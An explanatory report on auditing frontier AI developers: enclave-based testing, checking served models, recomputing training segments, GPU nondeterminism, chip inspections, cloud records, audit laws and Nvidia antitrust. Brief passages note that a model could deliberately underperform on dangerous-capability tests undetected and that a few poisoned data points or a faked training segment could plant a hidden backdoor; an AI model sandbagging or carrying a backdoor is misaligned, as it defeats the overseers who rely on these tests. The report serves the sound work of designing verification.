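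An enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. After the developer and the auditor check the attestation, the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases only a total score. It also publishes a signed statement in a public log, linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, the developer can load the same model into another enclave to serve customers. Each customer then gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

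The prototype ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time meant running the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The costs below are scaled up to a million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes:

| Setup | Cost per million tokens | Time |
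|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave | $58 | 6.3 days |
| Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | $26 | 5.7 days |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave | $1.20 | 1.4 hours |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran on a CPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with confidential computing could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use. At that price, a test of a few million tokens would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer.

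Compression is a more awkward problem because the auditor tests a slightly different model from the original. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, though differences in the setup explain part of the gap. The design includes a signed record that the compressed model is a copy of the original, but the auditor still has to decide whether its score applies to the original. An enclave also cannot detect whether a model is deliberately performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

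The participants also have to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. They could repeat the test on several vendors' enclaves so readers of the results could choose which attestation to believe, but each extra enclave is another place where the weights or questions could leak.

#### Checking a service from outside

Most customers don't get their answers from an enclave. A provider can save money by switching to a smaller or more compressed model when demand is high, without telling customers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also considers a provider that substitutes a version without safety training to reduce refusals. It proposes that the provider commit to one set of weights in advance, so that later checks can detect answers from any other model.

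An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also recompute the answers. *DiFR* (2025) scores each token against what the declared model and settings should have produced, then tests whether the differences are too large to be ordinary numerical noise.

*CertClaim* (2026) tests whether a coding service runs the model it declares, even when the auditor doesn't have the model's weights. The substitutes it misses are those most similar to the declared model, such as a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B, and a larger testing budget barely helps. A copy that behaves almost identically mainly harms the customer who paid for the original. A hidden backdoor would be more serious, and the test could miss it too, because it might change very few answers.

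### Recomputing part of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. Shavit's proposal builds on proof of learning, a method in which the auditor repeats only parts of the run.

The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The auditor picks one checkpoint at random, trains from it on the recorded data until the next, and compares the two results:

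distance between saved and recomputed weights < tolerance

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the auditor repeats ten of them, using 1% of the original compute. The auditor has a 65% chance of picking at least one faked segment if the developer faked 100, but only a 1% chance if the developer faked one. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can plant a backdoor, so one faked segment could be enough to do harm.

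The tolerance exists because honest recomputations rarely match exactly. Honest developers fail if it is too small, but if it is too large, a developer could invent a transcript that passes. Researchers have already found ways to fool early versions of the method. Shavit points out that auditors have an advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript before learning which checks they will run. Auditors can therefore keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

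Developers would also object to showing an auditor their data and weights. Shavit suggests doing the recomputation on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript, then loads the real files into the cluster. The auditor learns only whether the files passed.

### Why the auditor may need the same chips

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example of two Nvidia GPUs disagreeing about a very short calculation:

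65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, and an L40S returns 0. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so 0.001 can be lost when a chip adds it to a number as large as 65,504. Whether this happens depends on the order of the additions and on how many digits the chip keeps in intermediate results.

Training repeats such additions an enormous number of times. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same data order and random seed. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical models, while runs on different types gave different ones. The researchers attribute this to rounding and two hardware features. GPUs have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so software splits up the additions differently, and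 differences in memory speed change the order of the work.

The simplest solution is for the auditor to use the same type of GPU as the developer. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, requires a single GPU architecture. The software must also fix the order of operations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one method of doing so reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. It also reports that DeepSeek has made the training system for its V4 model repeatable from end to end. A leading developer could therefore make its computations exactly repeatable on matching hardware.

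#### Methods that work across chips

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get the same training result on different GPUs. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the output of each layer of the model, and logs which way it rounded in the cases where another GPU might have rounded differently. The auditor then repeats the training and follows the log in those cases. This produced identical models on all three GPU types tested, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

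Storage is the main difficulty. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, each training step of 512 tokens produced about 20 megabytes of logs. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes, and larger models would produce more per token.

Hawkeye leaves the work of verification to the auditor and requires no changes from the developer. Badash and colleagues inferred how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add numbers, then wrote software that reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. The auditor must know which GPU did the original work, which an attestation could confirm. Replaying GPU work on a CPU is slow, so the method suits spot checks better than long segments.

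Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) focus on running models in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. By fixing the order of every addition, they got identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. They also found that one model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave different answers. The mismatch looked just like a hardware effect, and an auditor who didn't notice the date could have accused an honest provider.

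Donaghy and colleagues cover the widest range of hardware. Anyone can replay a single step of Open-1B's training on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple chip, and should get the published result bit for bit, so the check needs no tolerance for small numerical differences. The run had 80,957 steps, and the plan is for many volunteers to check a few each. Making the results exactly reproducible made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. A developer might accept that for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, but a $500 million run would cost about $2.5 billion.

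These methods cover Nvidia's GPUs, and in one case CPUs and Apple's chips. None covers AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. To check a training run, an auditor can buy or rent matching Nvidia GPUs from many companies, but would have to rent Trainium from Amazon, which may also hold the records under examination. If a developer spreads one run over several vendors' chips, the auditor would need every type of chip used or have to accept a looser tolerance, which makes cheating easier.

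### How many chips to inspect

Recomputation can confirm the runs a developer declares. Shavit proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips to find undeclared runs. Firmware on each chip would save a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. The developer would then have to produce a training transcript that explains each hash.

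The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that took part in the undeclared run:

chance of missing the run = (1 − share of chips in the run)^(number of chips inspected)

If the run used 1% of the chips, each inspection has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that 299 inspections all miss it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the auditor has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from the run.

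| Share of registered chips in the run | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the total number of chips is large, it hardly affects how many inspections an auditor needs to find a run that uses a given share of them. For a run on 1% of the chips, the auditor needs about 299 inspections whether the total is 100,000 or ten million. But a run on a fixed number of chips uses a smaller share of the total as the world buys more, so finding it takes more inspections.

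Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that took part in the run but happened not to save a hash. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, about 5% will have saved none after a month, so the auditor needs 314 inspections instead of 299.

Inspecting enough chips to catch the largest training runs would be manageable. Shavit calculates that in a world with ten million H100s, about 6,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. The stock at the end of 2025 had about twice that much computing power, which implies about 12,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so a dozen inspectors would be enough. Catching runs a tenth of that size would take about ten times as many inspections.

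#### Chips outside the register

The calculation works only for chips the auditor could have picked. If an undeclared run uses chips that aren't on the register, the auditor won't find it even by sampling every registered chip.

Suppose the register covers only Nvidia's chips. With 299 inspections, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding a run that uses 1% of those chips. If the developer moved half of the run to TPUs, the run would use only 0.5% of the registered chips, and the chance would fall to 78%. If the developer moved all of it, the chance would be zero, even if the auditor inspected every Nvidia GPU.

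A developer with access to enough TPUs could easily do this. By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 4,000 H100s for a year at full speed, or perhaps 12,000 at a more realistic speed. Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, so such a run would use well under 1% of that capacity. Adding TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs to the register would close most of this gap, but the inspection firmware would then have to work on four companies' chips.

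Exemptions create a similar gap. Shavit would leave some chips unmonitored, such as those used for climate models or small research projects, because firmware can't easily tell that work from AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting small clusters, but warns that distributed training could undermine the exemption.

Network taps could make auditors less dependent on each vendor's firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the traffic into and out of a cluster, so that the cluster's owner can show that no undeclared work ran there. The design is meant to work without either side trusting the other's processors. Taps on individual chips would capture more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that they would be very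 difficult to build, because a chip exchanges terabytes of data per second with its memory and its neighbors. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap. Taps work with any vendor's chips, but auditors can install them only in clusters they know about.

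## Who holds the records, and whether an auditor can be independent

An auditor needs records from other companies to find out whether a developer has left any chips off the register. Chip vendors and cloud companies keep such records for their own business reasons, and each sees a different part of what the developer does.

| Record keeper | What the records show | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
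| Chip vendor | Chip models, quantities, dates and the direct buyer | The final owner and how anyone uses the chips |
| Cloud company | The customer, the size of the cluster, hours of use and power | The customer's code, data and model |
| Developer | The whole training run | Anything the developer wants to hide |

The vendor's records are the least informative for an auditor. Nvidia's distributors usually sell its chips to resellers, many of them small. IAPS considers it infeasible to follow every chip through this network and suggests tracing a random sample instead. Even a perfect list of chip owners would show only how much computing a company could have done.

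The developer's records are the most complete, and an auditor needs them to interpret the other records. But the developer is the company being audited, so the cloud company's records are usually the best independent check.

### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies help regulators oversee AI developers, much as banks help detect money laundering. A cloud company would verify its customers' identities, keep records of their computing, check some of their claims and, in some cases, cut off those who broke the rules. Each large cloud company serves several developers, so a regulator would have fewer companies to deal with.

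Much of the proposal relies on information that cloud companies already have. They record each customer's hardware and hours to bill for them, and customers can hardly alter those records. The companies also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their clusters running. A customer could change these patterns to disguise its work, but doing so would probably slow the work down. Cloud companies typically can't see a customer's code or training data, because they design their services to keep both private. A cloud company can therefore confirm that a developer rented 20,000 GPUs for three months, but not which model it trained on them.

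IAPS proposes that cloud companies use these records to calculate each customer's compute, then report it to BIS or accredited auditors:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and says it trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The claim implies 39% utilization, which is plausible. To pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in some American laws, the developer would have needed 64% utilization, which would be unusually high.

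However, an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If the developer used them throughout, the run would have passed the threshold at a utilization of about 32%. The invoice doesn't show the number format, so the auditor would also need technical data from the cloud company or details of the developer's code. If nobody measured utilization, IAPS suggests estimating it from power use or assuming a standard value, but a standard value could easily put this run on the wrong side of the threshold.

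The auditor may also want to know whether the chips were training a model. Heim and colleagues cite software that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers building such tools had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data center. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested these methods against customers who try to disguise their work.

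The US remote-access rule of November 2026 gives some cloud companies a new reason to keep good records. Its limit applies to the chips' peak performance, so a cloud company can check compliance from the number and type of chips, without estimating utilization. The rule does not give auditors access to the records of American developers.

### Accounting for all of a developer's compute

An auditor can use a figure for total compute even without knowing what each chip was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes compute accounting, in which the auditor measures the total and checks that the developer's declared uses account for a high fraction of it. Any large remainder could be an undeclared training run.

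An honest developer's declared total can also fall short of the cloud company's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The software had repeated some calculations instead of storing their results, to save memory. From its total alone, the cloud company could not tell the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations from a second, secret run. The auditor could repeat part of the declared run to see how much of the computation was redundant.

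The total must also cover every cloud company that the developer uses. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations on one cloud and refines it with another 4 × 10²⁵ on a second, the total passes 10²⁶, but neither cloud company can tell this from its own records. Perhaps only the developer knows that both stages involved the same model. IAPS suggests that cloud companies should share information to detect split workloads, as banks do to detect fraud.

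Financial accounts could help the auditor find a cloud company that the developer failed to mention. Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $520 million, and the developer would find it hard to hide that much spending from its accountants.

### A developer that rents and one that owns

If OpenAI trains a model on Nvidia GPUs rented from CoreWeave, CoreWeave has the invoices, and Nvidia or a server maker has a record of selling the GPUs to CoreWeave. If CoreWeave understated the size of OpenAI's cluster, an auditor might notice that CoreWeave owned more GPUs than it had billed customers for. OpenAI would probably need help from at least one outside company to hide a large training run. CoreWeave and Nvidia both profit from OpenAI's growth, but they would be taking a serious legal risk by helping it hide a run.

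Google owns most of the computing hardware it uses. It designs its own TPUs and trains its models on them, so no other company bills it for that computing time. According to TrendForce, Google has said that it trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs.

Other companies do have records of how Google gets its chips and power:

- Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has delivered to Google.
- TSMC knows how much silicon it has made for those TPUs.
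- Electricity suppliers know how much power they deliver to each Google data center.

Some of this information becomes public through securities filings. The journalist Tom Quinn describes one that disclosed a five-year agreement between Broadcom and Google, along with 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic. Chip manufacturers also send the US government quarterly reports on certain designers they supply, according to IAPS. Those reports identify the manufacturers' customers but don't cover how anyone uses the finished chips.

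Broadcom's delivery records put a limit on Google's total computing, but the limit is far too high to be much use in assessing a single model. At 30% utilization, the almost 4 million H100e of TPUs that Google owned at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day, so the records can't show whether Google trained one model or a hundred on that scale in a year. By contrast, in the earlier example of 20,000 rented H100s, the invoice alone limits the developer to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days, even if it used 8-bit numbers throughout.

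Google presumably has detailed logs of which teams used which TPUs. An auditor could learn a great deal from them, but the evidence would come from the company being audited.

### Whether a smaller Nvidia share makes audits harder

A shift from Nvidia's GPUs to captive chips could make the market less concentrated but developers harder to audit. If Google's share of new computing power rose by ten percentage points at Nvidia's expense, the HHI for chip design would fall from about 4,820 to 4,150. But if Google used all the extra chips for its own models, and they replaced Nvidia GPUs that cloud companies would have rented out, there would be no outside records of how another 10% of the world's new computing power was used.

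Other developers show that this result depends on who owns the chips as well as who designs them:

| Developer and chips | Owner of the chips | Outside records of use | Outside records of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on rented Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave | Cloud company's invoices | Nvidia and server makers |
| Anthropic on rented TPUs | Google | Google's invoices | Broadcom and TSMC |
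| Meta on its own Nvidia GPUs | Meta | None from a cloud company | Nvidia and server makers |
| Google on its own TPUs | Google | None from a cloud company | Broadcom and TSMC |

Buying chips from Nvidia doesn't necessarily give an auditor more outside evidence of how they are used, and Meta is the clearest example. Nvidia supplies most of Meta's computing power, but Meta is the only one of the five American hyperscalers that isn't a major cloud company, according to Epoch AI. When Meta trains a model in its own data center, an auditor has no more outside evidence of use than when Google does the same. If Meta replaced all its Nvidia GPUs with chips it designed itself, the auditor would lose Nvidia's sales records but might be able to use those of Meta's design partner.

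SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, Google has the same kinds of billing records that CoreWeave has for OpenAI. The main disadvantage for an auditor is that Google also designed the chips, so its records can't be checked against those of a separate chip vendor. The auditor could still compare them with Broadcom's.

A move to captive chips makes audits harder mainly when the designer uses the chips for its own models, and less so when it rents them to other developers. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show how Google divides its chips between these uses, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Selling TPUs could also make audits harder, because a developer that bought TPUs and ran them itself would no longer leave usage records with a cloud company.

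#### Checking a company's internal records

Heim and colleagues would apply the rules for cloud companies to companies that supply their own computing power, so Google couldn't avoid keeping records by calling its use internal. Its data-center staff would have to record the work of Google DeepMind much as they record Anthropic's.

This would give auditors the right kind of record but leave it under Google's control. An auditor could compare the logs with Broadcom's deliveries and with electricity use, then visit a random sample of data centers to see whether the chips were in the locations recorded in the logs. Financial auditors have long checked a company's own books in similar ways, so internal records can still be useful evidence.

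Inspectors can also be deceived during site visits. IAPS describes a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers allegedly stood in for the missing ones, so an inspector who only read serial numbers could have counted every dummy as a real server. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. IAPS recommends that inspectors check the identity of their guides and confirm that the equipment works.

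### What laws and pledges require

#### Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. Annual audits begin in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

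The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether the developer has followed the Act's safety rules, such as publishing a plan for catastrophic risks and complying with it. The audit section doesn't mention compute records. An auditor could argue that they are necessary because compute determines whether a model is covered by the Act, but a developer could reply that the audit is about its safety practices.

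The audit section also gives the auditor no right to demand records from Nvidia or a cloud company. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could make it hard to compare the developer's logs with a cloud company's invoices.

A developer's own compute count could therefore exempt it from the law. If it reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model instead of the true 1.1 × 10²⁶, and had no other model above the threshold, it might never hire an auditor who could find the error. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small amounts for a company with revenue above $500 million, although damage to its reputation could cost it more.

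The Illinois Act requires developers to undergo independent audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a significant new obligation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar transparency rules but don't require audits. Developers can meet some of the Illinois Act's requirements by following a federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

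#### The European Union

The EU AI Act deals with compute more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that threshold, and must record in the model's technical documentation the computing resources used to train it. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example would exceed the European threshold but not the one in Illinois.

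Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from the developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can therefore ask for the compute figure without having to show that it is relevant. But the figure still comes from the developer, and the Act doesn't require the developer's cloud company to confirm it.

#### The White House accord

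In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on AI models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

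The external auditor would assess whether a company's safeguards work as intended. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to other systems. None of the commitments it describes concerns compute records. Nvidia therefore seems to have made commitments about the safety of its own models, but not to have promised to show an auditor its sales records.

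Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, and the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Microsoft and Amazon hold many of the records that an auditor of OpenAI or Anthropic would want. The accord is not legally enforceable, so even a signatory could refuse an auditor's request for records without breaking the law.

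Congress has a broader proposal before it, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill and an October Reuters report about a dispute over how much of the industry's independent reviews should become public. Illinois has taken a middle position, requiring developers to publish each audit report but letting them redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

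### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The audit section also doesn't stop a developer from changing auditors every year until it finds a lenient one.

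Brundage and colleagues recommend stronger protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for auditors. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting their new role. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

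All large developers could pay into a fund for audits, with a public body assigning the auditors. An auditor would then have less to fear from giving a developer a bad report. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers might try to influence it instead of the auditors.

IAPS suggests accredited private auditors for export controls, partly because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. No such accreditation system exists yet. If one did, the same firms could perhaps learn to check cloud records for both export controls and safety audits. But the two jobs require different skills, since someone who can trace a shipment of GPUs may know little about model safety.

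The companies that supply the evidence can also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the Illinois law would bar them from auditing it, but it would still let an independent auditor rely on their records of Anthropic's computing. An auditor could reduce the risk by checking Google's invoices against Broadcom's deliveries and data on power use, but under the Illinois law it would need those companies to help voluntarily.

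## Whether more competition would help or hinder governance

An auditor who needs voluntary help from a few large companies is in a weak position, as is a customer with few other places to buy. Competition authorities, which exist largely to protect such customers, treat a concentrated market as a likely source of harm. Advocates of compute governance see some value in this concentration because it leaves a government with fewer companies to direct.

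### The case for competition and the case for a bottleneck

Jackson and Hogg accept that a company can earn a dominant position through innovation. In some of these markets, firms compete to become the main supplier for the next decade, and the prospect of winning justifies their spending on research. But the winner may then find it easier to protect its position than to keep improving its products. It might, for example, buy small rivals or offer rebates that customers lose if they buy elsewhere.

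A dominant vendor's rebates can make it hard for a rival to get started. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 GPUs, and the dominant vendor charges $37,000 each but takes 10% off the whole order if the customer buys at least 90,000. All 100,000 would then cost $3.33 billion. If the customer buys only 80,000, it loses the rebate and pays $2.96 billion, which is only $370 million less. To match the dominant vendor's offer, a rival supplying the other 20,000 with an equally good GPU would have to charge $18,500 or less for each, little more than half of the dominant vendor's discounted price.

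Jackson and Hogg want competition authorities to build up technical expertise and to look harder at small acquisitions and partnerships. They also suggest that authorities argue for public investment in open-source software and computing resources.

*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power. It describes compute as "profoundly monopolized" and argues that the companies controlling it gain political as well as economic power. It also argues that concentration makes AI less safe, because a failure at one dominant supplier affects everyone who relies on it, and because cloud companies protecting their positions race to release products before they are ready.

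The point about racing is debatable, because a cloud company with a secure monopoly would have little need to hurry. So the racing probably comes from rivalry between a few large companies, and more rivals could make it worse.

Vipra and Myers West were also wary of using compute as a means of control, because people with very different aims had all chosen it. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, had proposed selling chips only to firms that could show safe and ethical uses. Whoever judged those firms would have a great deal of power over who could build AI. Vipra and Myers West pointed to nondiscrimination rules, which governments have used to limit monopolies over critical infrastructure, as a historical model. Such a rule for GPUs could require Nvidia to offer similar customers the same terms. It would reduce Nvidia's power over them, and the government would still have only one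 company's orders to check.

Sastry and colleagues value the small number of suppliers, though they share some of AI Now's concern about concentrated power.

A monopoly's high prices keep large clusters out of most people's reach, which one could also cite in its defense, but they do little to restrain the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI can contract for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity. Vipra and Myers West noted that the largest academic model had used only 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Independent auditors who want to recompute part of a training run also have to pay Nvidia's prices, directly or through a cloud company.

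### Antitrust investigations of Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. In September 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*, officials were examining three main accusations:

- Nvidia delayed orders from customers that also used rival chips.
- It made cloud companies buy its networking equipment along with its GPUs.
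- It charged more for networking if a customer chose another vendor's accelerators.

Nvidia denied all the allegations. It also denied receiving a subpoena, though it acknowledged a request for information.

By late October 2026, US Justice Department officials were asking about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Among other things, they asked whether Nvidia had offered more GPUs to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it had, a customer short of GPUs would have had a reason to buy Nvidia's other products even when a rival's were better. The department had not announced a case, and the investigation may not lead to one.

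Prosecutors also subpoenaed Nvidia in 2026, but as a witness in criminal investigations of chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*.

The French case may be the closest to a decision. Investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing that later led to a case about Nvidia. In mid-2024, the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Its head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, said in July 2026 that the investigation was nearly over but gave no date for a ruling, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 December, France hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities about the main resources needed to build AI, which the French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence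 (2026), announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit*.

In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs between jobs. That same month, China's market regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 approval to buy Mellanox. In September 2025, during trade talks between China and the United States, the regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia and said it would investigate further. Beijing may also have wanted leverage in the talks.

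Most of these complaints concern how Nvidia sells its chips, which limits the conflict between antitrust and compute governance. If a court banned bundling or favoritism in allocating GPUs, Nvidia would still have its sales records and the keys that sign its firmware. A breakup would change more. Trump was tempted by the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, but he did not pursue it.

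### Deals with rivals, platforms and customers

#### Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer, without formally buying the company. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4% As DOJ Probes Whether $20B Groq Deal Dodges* puts the arrangement at $20 billion, which is 40 times Groq's expected revenue for 2025.

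Soon after Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid a merger review. The department may fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal call deals of this kind "de facto mergers". Nvidia says the deal rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers.

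Groq still sells cloud computing. Because the license is nonexclusive, another chip company could in principle license the same technology, but without the executives who left. AI developers looking for an inference chip from a company independent of Nvidia now have one fewer strong candidate.

#### Hugging Face and cluster software

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts millions of open-source AI models, datasets and applications. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI.

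Jensen Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' chips and won't require Nvidia's, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia could keep this promise and still favor its own chips. For example, its engineers could optimize each popular model for Nvidia GPUs by release day, while AMD users waited weeks for a version that ran equally well.

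Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia influence over developers who publish open models, including some who train them on other companies' chips. A government could then ask one large American company to take down a dangerous model. That would reduce casual downloads but wouldn't remove copies people had already made.

Nvidia has also bought SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns jobs to chips in supercomputers, including some relevant to national security. The purchase worried AI specialists who use the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. The software's logs could help an auditor establish what a cluster did, and open code would at least let the auditor check how the software produced them.

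#### Investments in developers

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave. Its high margins make such investments cheaper than they would be for most rivals. At a gross margin of 75%, GPUs that sell for $1 billion cost Nvidia about $250 million. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a developer that spends all of it on Nvidia's GPUs, it gets a $1 billion stake for about $250 million. A vendor with a 50% margin would spend $500 million for the same stake. The advantage shrinks when GPUs are scarce, since Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else for cash.

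According to a Financial Times report cited by International Business Times, Nvidia was also working with firms such as Apollo and Blackstone on a $500 billion package to finance AI infrastructure. Nvidia would then supply many data centers and also have some influence over which ones get built.

Owning a stake in a developer doesn't necessarily give Nvidia control over it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered large amounts of computing capacity from Nvidia's rivals. But a stake gives Nvidia a second reason, besides sales, to want the developer to grow. An auditor who relies on Nvidia's sales records or attestation should take that into account.

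### Whether a dominant vendor is easier to regulate

US officials have gotten quick results from Nvidia. In May 2025, investigators asked it for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. In November 2026, Nvidia's board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and the company began recruiting a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

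A dominant company also has more to gain from fighting a rule. Suppose a proposed rule would cost the accelerator industry $10 billion, split in proportion to sales. Nvidia had about 81% of spending in 2025, so it would bear about $8.1 billion and could justify a large lobbying campaign. One of ten equal vendors would bear $1 billion and might leave the lobbying to the other nine. Vendors can share the cost of lobbying through trade associations, but they don't always want the same thing.

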